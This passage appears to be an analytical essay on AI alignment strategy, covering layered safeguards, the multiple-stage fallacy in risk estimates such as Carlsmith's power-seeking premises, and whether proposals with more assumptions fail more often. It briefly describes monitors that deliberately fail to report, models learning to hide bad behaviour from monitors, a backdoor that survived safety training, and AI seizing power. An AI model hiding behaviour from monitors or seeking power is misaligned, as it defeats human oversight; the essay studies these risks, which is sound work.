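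Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two lines of defence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The first is training meant to produce an aligned model, with AI helping people judge the model's work. The second assumes that the training has failed and treats the model like an employee who can't be trusted, monitoring it and limiting its access. They write that the first line could be enough in principle but will leave some holes in practice.

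In outline, this plan is similar to what Coral asks for, since it has a main defence and a fallback. The disagreement is over how good the main defence has to be before anyone builds the system. Coral could replace the hidden keys with a well-tested hash function, but alignment researchers have nothing comparable. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the lack of a good cipher doesn't make twenty bad ones any stronger, and that a developer without a main defence should wait.

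The case for stacking safeguards is strongest when the alternative is a single imperfect one. In the example with the shared cause, three layers cut the risk from 10% to about 1%, which is a worthwhile improvement. But 1% is still too high if the harm would be catastrophic, and more layers of the same kind hardly lower it. Reducing it much further requires finding out what the layers have in common.

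In OpenAI's plan, all the training measures act on one network, so a mistake about how that network generalizes could weaken them all at once. OpenAI tests its safeguards individually and as a complete system, but only tests of the complete system can show whether the safeguards fail at the same time. Google DeepMind's two lines of defense also overlap. The methods that help people judge a model during training may be used in the most capable monitors too, so a bias that people share could affect both lines. DeepMind's whole plan also assumes that AI will not improve in large, sudden jumps.

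Shah and colleagues recognise some of these connections. They want different people to build and attack the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to have the same blind spots. They require arguments based on monitoring to allow for monitors that are misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they see. They also suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because this could teach the model to hide bad behaviour and so make the monitor ineffective.

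## Multiplying stages: when a long list of conditions misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of conditions can make any conclusion look unlikely, including that a safety proposal will work. For example, multiplying the failure rates of ten safeguards can make a disaster look almost impossible. Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, and his main example came from politics.

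In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

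By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. By Silver's figures, it should have been 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low forecast in August might have been reasonable. He objected that Silver gave Trump only a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, even assuming he had already passed the first four.

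### How the multiplication goes wrong

The rule for multiplying probabilities is not in doubt. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, joked that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", which is the belief that this equation is false:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Mistakes come from the numbers people put into the equation.

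One mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the stages without conditioning each one on the earlier stages. Suppose a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance that the first bean drawn is blue is 1/3, and so is the chance that the hundredth is. The chance that all 100 are blue is also 1/3, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying the 100 separate probabilities would wrongly give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

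Elections are less tidy, but a similar calculation works. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate who would pass each stage with probability 0.95, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one who would pass each with probability 0.45. His overall chance of passing any given stage is then 0.5, as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of passing all six is 8%, not the 1.6% that comes from multiplying the six probabilities together. After four wins, the chance that he is a strong candidate has risen from 10% to 69%, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 68%, close to the markets' estimate.

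People who understand conditional probabilities, as Silver certainly did, can still update too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages rarely changes someone's view of him as much as watching him win them would. In the example above, someone who imagines those four wins has to go from seeing him as a probable loser to seeing him as a probable winner.

Treating an optional stage as required is also a mistake. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to get through the "Endgame" stage. If there are several ways to reach an outcome, multiplying the probabilities of the stages in one of them gives only the probability of reaching it that way.

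These mistakes matter more in longer lists because people are reluctant to give probabilities near 0 or 1. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will give any ten-stage event at most an 11% chance. Yudkowsky warned that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

The Trump forecast is weaker evidence that multiplying stages misleads than it might seem, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* also offers a different explanation. It says analysts had committed themselves to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely choose the nominee, and then found it hard to accept the polls. Someone who held that theory would have given Trump a low chance without dividing the race into stages.

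### Where multiplying stages works

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would succeed, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, as he had said in a footnote. He knew of no other route to success likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

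Kaufman admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine being in a world where several surprising things have already happened. But he thought the method was usually better than guessing the final number directly. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, by multiplying the share who get through each step.

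A company that multiplies the stages of its website's sales funnel avoids the main mistakes almost automatically. It measures what share of the people who reach the payment page go on to pay, so the figure is conditional on the earlier steps. It has thousands of cases to count, and usually only one route leads to a sale. People forecasting advanced AI have no such measured rates or large set of past cases, and more than one route can lead to the same outcome.

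Good forecasters use the method in harder cases too. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as wars, and that working through the steps corrects for this. The longest chain this forecaster remembered using had four steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

That discussion concerned Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated in six steps the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power their designers didn't intend them to have. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The report covers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real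 power.

The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with two later sets. Nate Soares of MIRI gave quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The last column comes from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, whose answers Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability is supposed to assume that the premises above it are true.

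| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
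| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in the report. He granted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, which he thought might add a percentage point or two to his estimate. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. But he warned that using fewer premises can hide how many assumptions an argument depends on. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

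Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected to the result more than to any one premise. He thought the world already looked headed for such a catastrophe, and asked what it would have to look like before Carlsmith's method gave a high number. He suggested that an answer of about 95% against catastrophe probably pointed to a mistake in the method. He accepted that such confidence is sometimes right, as when someone predicts that a ball drawn from an urn of seventeen colours won't be magenta.

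Soares suggested that the method might have gone wrong because someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each premise will give it a probability near 50%. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures. When Soares tested himself, he got 77% with the three-premise version and 69% with six, even though he was watching for this effect.

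Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need many things to be true. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should get a very low probability, and multiplying is the right way to assess it. The skill is in dividing an argument according to its real uncertainties. If several premises share a cause, that cause should become a premise. For Trump, that premise might have been "Trump is a really effective campaigner". Carlsmith could think of a few such causes for AI risk, including very rapid progress and general incompetence in society's response. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives.

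Based on Soares's numbers, the method seems to explain only a small part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Dividing the argument more finely lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version. Most of that gap comes from the third, fourth and fifth premises, where they disagree about the world. Carlsmith had expected this, and told another critic of his method that arguing about the premises would be more productive.

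The superforecasters provide a little more evidence that multiplying lowers the answer. When asked for an overall probability, they gave 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their answers to the separate premises. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction. But the 0.2% is the product of the group's median answers, which can differ from the median of each person's own product, so some of the gap may not be due to the fallacy.

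In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish a new number for each premise, but in his replies to Soares he said he was thinking of revising the fifth because a world with a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI might be quite likely to end in complete loss of control. Doubling its probability to 80% would by itself bring the product to 10%.

### The mirror error

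The argument has continued over newer estimates. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, estimated a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. He multiplied the chances that people build superintelligent agents (90%), that ordinary training fails to align them (30%), that better alignment methods also fail (30%), that nobody shuts the project down after a near miss (40%), and that the AI can then defeat humanity (80%). He said each probability was conditional on the earlier steps.

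Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so is not enough. If ordinary training has failed, one likely reason is that alignment is hard, which makes the better methods in the third step more likely to fail too. Yet Bentham's Bulldog gave both steps the same 30%. Raising the third to 60% would double his answer to 5.2%. Harms also thought the list left out some routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing control as AI outcompetes them.

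Harms then used the method to reach the opposite conclusion. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each one. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving it is reasonable. But if the same guess applies to every year, the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

An argument for disaster that lists a hundred ways to die is disjunctive, since any one of them would be enough. Listing many routes to a conclusion inflates its probability for the same reason that listing many requirements lowers it. If ten routes each seem to have a 10% chance, the probability that at least one happens is about 65% if they are independent, and only 10% if all ten depend on the same thing. Adding the chances would wrongly give 100%. People seldom write out this sum, and are more likely to say that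 "the case is disjunctive" and leave readers to assume that the total must be large.

The answer can therefore depend on whether catastrophe or survival has to meet all the conditions. With six premises at even odds, a catastrophe that needs all of them has a 1 in 64 chance, which leaves survival with 63 in 64. Soares suggested also listing everything survival needs. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying them gives survival a 22.5% chance, though he said these weren't his real numbers.

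Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions, since people might, for example, survive with less than 20 years. Critics make the same objection to his own list. If one list puts catastrophe at 5% and another puts survival at 22.5%, nearly three quarters of the probability is unaccounted for, so at least one list must contain a condition that isn't needed or a probability that is too low.

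### Two dozen things that change at once

Safety proposals are especially easy to treat this way because a safety argument is already a list of things that must be true. Zack Davis raised the problem in a fictional dialogue between Doomimir, who expects AI to kill everyone, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful.

Doomimir divides the future into a period when people can still correct AI and a later one when AI can overpower them. Suppose two dozen things change between the two periods. Even if developers foresee three quarters of the changes and prepare for them, some of their solutions won't work on the first try, and they will be unprepared for the remaining changes. He says people don't succeed at that sort of task in real life.

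Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy that Doomimir has mocked in others. If each of 24 solutions has a 0.95 chance of working and the chances are independent, the chance that all of them work is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. For an overall chance of 0.9, each would need a chance of about 0.996, which sounds absurdly confident. She compares this reasoning to arguing that nobody could build an AI that makes enjoyable pictures because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Such systems exist because these abilities aren't independent. Doomimir calls the question stupid but doesn't answer it.

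Without independence, the same 24 probabilities allow any overall probability from 0 to 0.95, so her arithmetic doesn't show that 0.29 is too low. She does show that the number of changes can't settle the matter until Doomimir explains how the failures are related.

One reader replied that nobody got image generators right on the first try. The early ones were terrible, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. This is a good answer to her example, but the argument now depends on the claim that some failures will first appear when it is too late to correct them, rather than on multiplying stages.

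Another reader questioned whether the dangerous period has to begin at a fixed level of AI ability. If safeguards improve along with AI, a system that could overpower people today might not be able to in ten years, and the two dozen changes might never come all at once. But the reader doubted that safeguards could keep up with far more capable AI unless AI development slowed down.

Byrnes had no firm view of Doomimir's case, but he suggested evidence that could bear on it. If a team fixes problem A after noticing it, then does the same with B and C, we should expect it to be less likely to prevent problem D. There is more reason for hope if a team has prevented every problem while the stakes were low, or if a kind of system never had such problems.

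An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a team is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent team prevents each problem with probability 0.99, and an ordinary team does so with probability 0.7.

| What the team has done so far | Chance it is excellent | Chance it prevents the next problem | Chance it prevents the next 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 85% | 39% |
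| Prevented ten problems out of ten | 97% | 98% | 76% |
| Faced one problem and fixed it only afterwards | 3% | 71% | 3% |

The team with the perfect record is more likely to solve all 24 new problems than multiplying Simplicia's 0.95 for each would suggest, because its successes have a common cause. But the record comes from the safe period, and optimists and pessimists about generalization disagree about whether good results from that period carry over.

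AI companies mostly have a record of fixing problems after they appear. That record is still useful, since most engineering works that way, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle problems that appear only after people can no longer correct the AI.

So Davis's suspicion is right about Doomimir's argument as Doomimir states it. A pessimist can repair the argument by dropping the list and arguing that all the solutions share a weakness, namely that people developed and tested them only on AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say something close to this when they argue the point at length. The repaired argument depends on one claim instead of 24, and the number of things that change doesn't determine whether that claim is true.

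### Checking a list of conditions

Three questions catch most of these mistakes, whether the list supports a safety proposal or attacks one.

1. **Is each condition necessary?** Suppose that one condition is false and the rest are true. If the outcome could still happen, either drop the condition or add the probability of getting there without it.
2. **Is each probability conditional on the earlier ones?** Imagine that the earlier conditions have all come true, and ask what would best explain that. If the explanation also makes the next condition more likely, its probability should go up.
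3. **Would a different division give a different answer?** Merge some conditions, split others, and write a list for the opposite conclusion. The probabilities of the two conclusions should add up to one.

Weak-to-strong training illustrates the third question. Someone might assign a probability of 0.8 to the claim that good behaviour generalizes, and then 0.8 to each of the four narrower claims behind it, which multiply to 0.41. The two answers can't both be right, so the person has to decide whether they overlooked real doubts when judging the single claim or mostly counted one doubt four times when judging the narrower ones.

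In iterated amplification, one condition may make another more likely, and one might be met in two ways. Christiano's three assumptions (amplification, informed oversight and reliability) multiply to 0.34 at 0.7 each. But amplification is meant to produce the overseer, so if it works, informed oversight should be more likely, perhaps 0.9, which raises the product to 0.44. Reliability could come from finding the situations in which the model behaves badly or from showing that there are none. A critic who counts these as two separate requirements, at 0.7 each, gets 0.31 for the whole plan. If either is enough and they are independent, the result is 0.57.

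## Does the number of assumptions predict which proposals fail?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI alignment proposals with more assumptions fail more often. Checking a list of conditions can correct someone's probability estimates, but it can't answer that question. Researchers would have to record the assumptions behind many proposals and see what became of them.

The closest thing to a dataset on this question is an annual review of the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 research agendas, and its compilers spent roughly two hours on each. The first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, opens with the complaint that the field has no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The compilers now move inactive agendas to a section called the Graveyard, as their *Methodology* page explains.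 They also tag each agenda with the problems it might help to solve, but not with the assumptions it makes. For example, the 2025 edition links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values.

### What counts as failure

People say that a proposal "failed" when any of four different things has happened:

1. **Someone has shown that a necessary assumption is false.** This happened to debate in 2020, when liars turned out to be able to hide a flaw that neither side could find.
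2. **The authors have given up.** Christiano and his colleagues dropped the idea of penalizing complicated reporters in the same report that described it.
3. **Developers have rejected it because of its cost.** Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, know of no leading AI system trained by iterated amplification. They put this down to the expense of having a person split up every task.
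4. **Nobody has run a decisive test.** Weak-to-strong training has done well on some tasks, but nobody has tried it on a model far more capable than people.

Only the first is a failure of the safety argument, and even then the method might still be safe for a reason nobody has written down.

Giving up on an idea is weak evidence against it. Alignment researchers now rarely work on quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the better ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. Yet developers who use reinforcement learning often get a similar effect by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They do this mostly to keep the model's output from turning to gibberish, not because of the safety argument.

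The fourth outcome is the most common, even for proposals with good test scores. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents developed new alignment training methods, describe their tests as only proxies for misalignment in real use. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A proposal can also fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes between a research programme whose researchers know they can't find a way to align the next AI and one whose results look convincing but contain a serious error that nobody has caught. A study that relied on researchers' own reports would count the second programme as a success.

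Under a strict definition, which avoids some of this confusion, a proposal has failed if evidence shows that one of its original necessary assumptions is false for the systems it was meant to cover. This definition still misses errors that nobody has found.

### Seven proposals and twenty assumptions

The table applies this definition to seven proposals. For six, it uses the assumptions that the proposers stated when they introduced or first defended the proposal. For reading a model's reasoning, it uses the five assumptions needed to rely on the monitor alone.

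| Proposal | Assumptions at the outset | Number | What has given way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | A group of copies does better than one copy; a smarter overseer can recognise harmful choices; developers can find a model's worst behaviour or rule it out | 3 | None, though in 2020 Christiano concluded that the method was unlikely to be a complete solution |
| Debate, 2018 | Lying is harder than refuting a lie; people judge well; training finds honest play and stays there | 3 | The first, in 2020 |
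| Penalty on complicated reporters, 2021 | Translating what a model knows stays simpler than simulating a person | 1 | None, but the authors rejected the idea at once because of a plausible counterexample |
| Weak-to-strong training, 2023 | The strong model already has the right concept, so weak labels only have to point to it | 1 | None, though early results on preferences were poor |
| Reading a model's reasoning, 2025 | Serious harm takes long reasoning; the model has to write it down; a monitor can understand the text; the text includes the incriminating part; the monitor recognises the problem | 5 | The second was weakening by late 2026 |
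| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | An honest prover knows the subclaims; it has a stable argument; the estimator has somewhat more computing power; training finds a good estimator; people judge the last step correctly | 5 | None |
| ARC's plan to explain networks, 2026 | Everything a network does has a good explanation; finding it is not much harder than training the network | 2 | None |

Of the 20 assumptions, one has turned out to be false and another is weakening. The false one belonged to a proposal with three assumptions, which is in the middle of the range. The weakening one belongs to one of the two proposals with five.

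A rank correlation can summarize how the number of assumptions relates to outcomes. It compares the proposals' ranking by number of assumptions with their ranking by outcome, and runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the same ranking).

| Which proposals count as failures | Rank correlation with the number of assumptions |
|---|---|
| Debate only | 0.10 |
| Debate and reading a model's reasoning | 0.49 |
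| Those two and the penalty on complicated reporters | 0.07 |

None of these correlations is close to significant at the 5% level. With seven cases, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 or stronger, in either direction, to be significant, which means that chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

That threshold assumes no ties, but most of the outcomes here are tied, so significance is even harder to reach. If only one of the seven proposals has failed, it would have the longest list of assumptions one time in seven by chance, so no result could be significant. If two have failed and no two proposals have the same number of assumptions, the failed proposals would have the two longest lists by chance one time in 21, or just under 5%. Even this perfect result would be barely significant, and only if the researcher had decided beforehand to test only whether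 failed proposals have longer lists.

So the tally gives no good reason to think that longer lists predict failure, but it is much too small to rule this out.

### The most used methods have long lists of failure modes

Dung and Mai's table allows another rough comparison. A method that fails under some condition assumes that the condition won't arise, so their count of failure modes is also a count of assumptions. The table lists their totals alongside the available evidence on use.

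| Method | Failure modes, out of 7 | Unclear | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on AI feedback (RLAIF) | 6 | 0 | Regular use by AI companies |
| Weak-to-strong training | 6 | 0 | 2 to 20 full-time researchers |
| Training on human feedback (RLHF) | 5 | 0 | A standard step in training chatbots |
| Debate | 5 | 1 | Research only |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 0 | An active research topic |
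| Iterated amplification | 2 | 0 | No leading model trained this way |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 | Early research |

The two methods that developers use most have five and six failure modes, compared with one and two for the two they use least. Arb Research estimated that in some sense more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models by training on their outputs, a category that includes both kinds of feedback. The estimate for weak-to-strong training comes from *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. These figures are from November 2025, but feedback was still the usual way to train assistants in 2026.

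Suppose feedback training is used most, followed by representation engineering, then weak-to-strong training and debate (tied), and finally amplification and Scientist AI (tied). The rank correlation between a method's number of failure modes and its use is then about 0.6. This isn't statistically significant either, but if developers avoided methods with many failure modes, we would expect a negative correlation.

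However, use is a poor measure of success. Dung and Mai point out that training on human feedback makes a model better at following instructions and less likely to insult customers, so a company would want it even if it did nothing to prevent catastrophes. Companies can have good reasons to use a method that will stop working once models become more capable.

Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave a model a "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against hostile inputs did not remove the backdoor, even when combined.

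A method can also have more known failure modes because people have used it more. Dung and Mai mark training on human feedback as prone to misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow task to other situations, because researchers have seen this in models trained that way. They see no particular reason to expect it in Scientist AI, but nobody has built a powerful Scientist AI to check. If people had used the two methods equally, their numbers of known failure modes might be closer.

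The totals also leave out some assumptions. Dung and Mai counted only failure modes that many methods might share. Their example of what this excludes is the claim that it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods in a debate. That is close to the assumption that failed in 2020, so debate's total of five doesn't include its best-known failure.

### Why the counts are unreliable

The number of assumptions depends on how finely someone divides them, and three defensible ways of counting give different correlations. If monitoring counts as a failure, the correlation for the seven proposals is 0.49 when weak-to-strong training has a single assumption. But weak-to-strong training needs at least four narrower things to be true, and counting those lowers the correlation to 0.32. The correlation is 0.18 if weak-to-strong training keeps its single assumption and amplification and debate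 each get only the one that their first papers called "key" or "central".

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has the same problem. It lists the assumptions behind steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it is running. Seven of them begin with "assume", including that the model learns roughly human concepts and that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practised it, but the list contains 12 claims in all. The entry for inoculation prompting has an identical list, although that method changes a model's training rather than the running model. The entry for weak-to-strong training gives a three-step plan and no assumptions. Anyone who took counts straight from the review would conclude that steering depends on 12 assumptions and weak-to-strong training on none.

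Careful authors tend to list more assumptions, whereas a less thorough team might present the same idea with none. This might hide a real relationship between the number of assumptions and failure, if careful authors also write better proposals. It could also create a false one, because people can more easily refute an assumption that is written down.

Repairing a proposal also adds assumptions, as it did for debate. The tally counts debate's two versions separately, which makes the older one look simpler. Counting them as one proposal would require choosing which year's assumptions to use.

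The proposals have also had very different amounts of time to fail. Critics have had eight years to find problems with amplification and debate, but ARC set out its current two-part bet only in 2026. The seven proposals aren't a random sample either, since people found them all interesting enough to argue about, and Christiano helped devise four of them.

The most serious limitation is that nobody has tried any of these proposals on a vastly superhuman system. People may be able to judge arguments between debaters slightly more capable than they are, but not between debaters who are far more capable. A tally made in 2026 can include only the assumptions that fail early. If the failures that matter come later, a method with a good record so far could still stop working.

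### What forecasters found about simple methods

Forecasters have much better records, because they can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. Across the 25 papers that gave figures, the errors of complex methods were 27% larger on average.

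Green and Armstrong's review doesn't show that short lists of assumptions are better, because its definition of simplicity explicitly excludes the number of variables. They called a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works. One of the most successful simple models in their review had 27 variables. Andreas Graefe built it by taking every distinct variable from nine models of US presidential elections and giving them all equal weight. Its error was 48% lower than the typical error of the nine models and 29% lower than that of the most accurate one.

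Green and Armstrong's finding is closer to Coral's advice in MIRI's dialogue, which was to simplify the reasoning about a system rather than the system itself. It can't show whether more variables make forecasts worse. When the two asked other researchers for contrary evidence, most of the suggested studies didn't count because they equated complexity with the number of variables.

The 27% figure is also rough. Green and Armstrong decided for themselves which methods were complex, called their assessments crude, and did not claim to have found every relevant study. Their evidence ends in 2015, and forecasting software has changed a lot since then.

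The shrinking gap between simple and complex methods in three forecasting competitions may be more useful for judging alignment proposals. In the 1982 competition, the errors of the simplest methods were 34% smaller than those of the complex ones. The gap was 27% in 1993 and only about 1% in 2000. Green and Armstrong presume that the entrants had learned which complex methods failed badly and stopped entering them.

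Something similar could happen in alignment. If researchers discard their most far-fetched ideas before publishing, the published proposals with many assumptions will mostly rely on good ones. Among published proposals, the number of assumptions might then be unrelated to failure, even though adding a doubtful assumption to any of them would still make it worse.

### One assumption beneath many theorems

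In October 2026, a large number of results in theoretical computer science lost their support at once. They depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, every algorithm's running time would also grow exponentially, taking at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number c greater than zero.

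Researchers proved that many other problems are hard if ETH is true. For example, ETH would imply that the obvious way to find k points in a network that are all connected to each other is essentially the best possible. Then an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, which makes ETH false. Anthropic published its own refutation, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

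Many of those hardness results depended on only one unproved assumption, by the usual count, and people had good reason to trust it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why he believed ETH and two similar conjectures. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and not found any. He admitted that he had no stronger evidence, such as a theorem showing that a faster algorithm would have sweeping consequences.

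All three conjectures were disproved within about a month. A fourth that he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so he was "1-for-4". These results weaken the case for replacing several doubtful assumptions with one that experts have failed to break, as Coral did with her hash function. Years of failed attacks are evidence for an assumption, but they reflect only the methods people had tried, and AI systems searched in ways that people had not.

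A claim can still be true after an assumption behind it fails, though. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the results researchers derived from ETH may still be true but now need other proofs. The new algorithm also gives no new results for some well-known hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

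The refutation has no direct practical effect either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The refutation therefore wouldn't have affected anyone who had relied on ETH to predict how long a real computer would take to solve a real problem.

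The margins were also tiny for the other two conjectures. One was that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps, and Anthropic reduced the exponent to 1.9992. Gasarch suggested replacing it with the weaker conjecture that the exponent can't go below 1.5. As with debate, the replacement assumption would support weaker conclusions.

An assumption in a safety argument can be false by a small or a large margin. "The monitor catches every attempt at sabotage" is false whether the monitor misses one attempt in a million or half of them. A study that recorded only whether each assumption was true would treat these cases alike, so it would also need to record whether the error was large enough to change the argument's conclusion.

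The collapse of ETH also affects how to count cases. A hundred theorems that depended on it would look like a hundred failures of proposals with one assumption, but they amount to one event. If the outcomes of n cases all have the same correlation r with each other, the cases are worth only this many independent ones for estimating a failure rate:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Seven cases with a correlation of 0.3 between them provide as much information as 2.5 independent cases. Alignment proposals have a lot in common, since most of them depend on how trained models generalize. The tally of seven proposals may therefore contain even less information than it seems to.

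### A study that could answer the question

A better study would have to start before anyone knew the outcomes. It could have five steps:

1. Choose the proposals on a fixed date from an existing list such as the Arb Research census, and keep following those that go quiet.
2. Have at least three raters separately list the assumptions that each safety argument needs, then ask the authors to correct mistakes.
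3. Measure how well the raters agree, before they discuss their lists.
4. Record each rater's probability for every assumption and for the proposal as a whole.
5. After two, five and ten years, have other people judge what happened without seeing the lists or the forecasts.

The raters would need a rule for splitting claims into separate assumptions. For instance, they could split a claim in two only if one half could be true while the other was false, and if different evidence would bear on each. They would then count "people judge well" and "training finds honest play" as two assumptions, and two phrasings of the same worry as one.

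Raw agreement between raters can be misleading, because people sometimes agree by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters consider 100 claims and decide whether the argument needs each one. They agree on 80. If each had said "yes" at random half the time, they would have agreed on about 50, so kappa is 0.6. If kappa were near zero, the number of assumptions would mostly depend on who counted them, and there would be little point in continuing to the later steps.

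With the recorded probabilities, the researchers could compare four predictors of failure: the number of assumptions, the probability of the weakest one, the product of all the probabilities, and the rater's overall judgment. They could turn the number of assumptions into a forecast by giving every assumption the same probability. They could then score each forecast by squaring its difference from the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the proposal succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. If the number of assumptions predicted failure as well as the other three, critics would have some justification for objecting to long lists. If the weakest assumption predicted it better, critics would do better to look for that assumption.

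The small number of proposals is a bigger obstacle than the method. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true, 10% of proposals with one assumption would fail, compared with 41% of those with five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% level, a study would need about 30 proposals of each kind. The census has about 70 agendas, but few of them will get a decisive test. If a third of proposals did, the study would have to follow about 180 to end up with 60 that had been tested.

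The listing would take comparatively little time. If three raters each spent two hours per agenda on 70 agendas, as long as the census compilers spent on an entry, it would take 420 hours. The raters would have to check the source material by hand. A commenter who spoke for one of the groups in the 2025 census reported that the titles of three of the group's listed works appeared to be invented, although the links were correct.

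Judging the outcomes blind would also be difficult. Anyone qualified to judge whether debate has failed has probably heard of it, and may know how many of its assumptions critics object to. The study could show judges one assumption at a time, with the later evidence about it, without saying which proposal it came from or how many other assumptions that proposal made. This would work better for a general claim, such as "finding a flaw is as easy as hiding one", than for one that mentions a particular method.

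Some assumptions could be settled fairly soon, such as ARC's hypothesis that explaining a network is not much harder than training it. Others might still be unsettled in ten years, such as whether people can judge debates between vastly superhuman systems.
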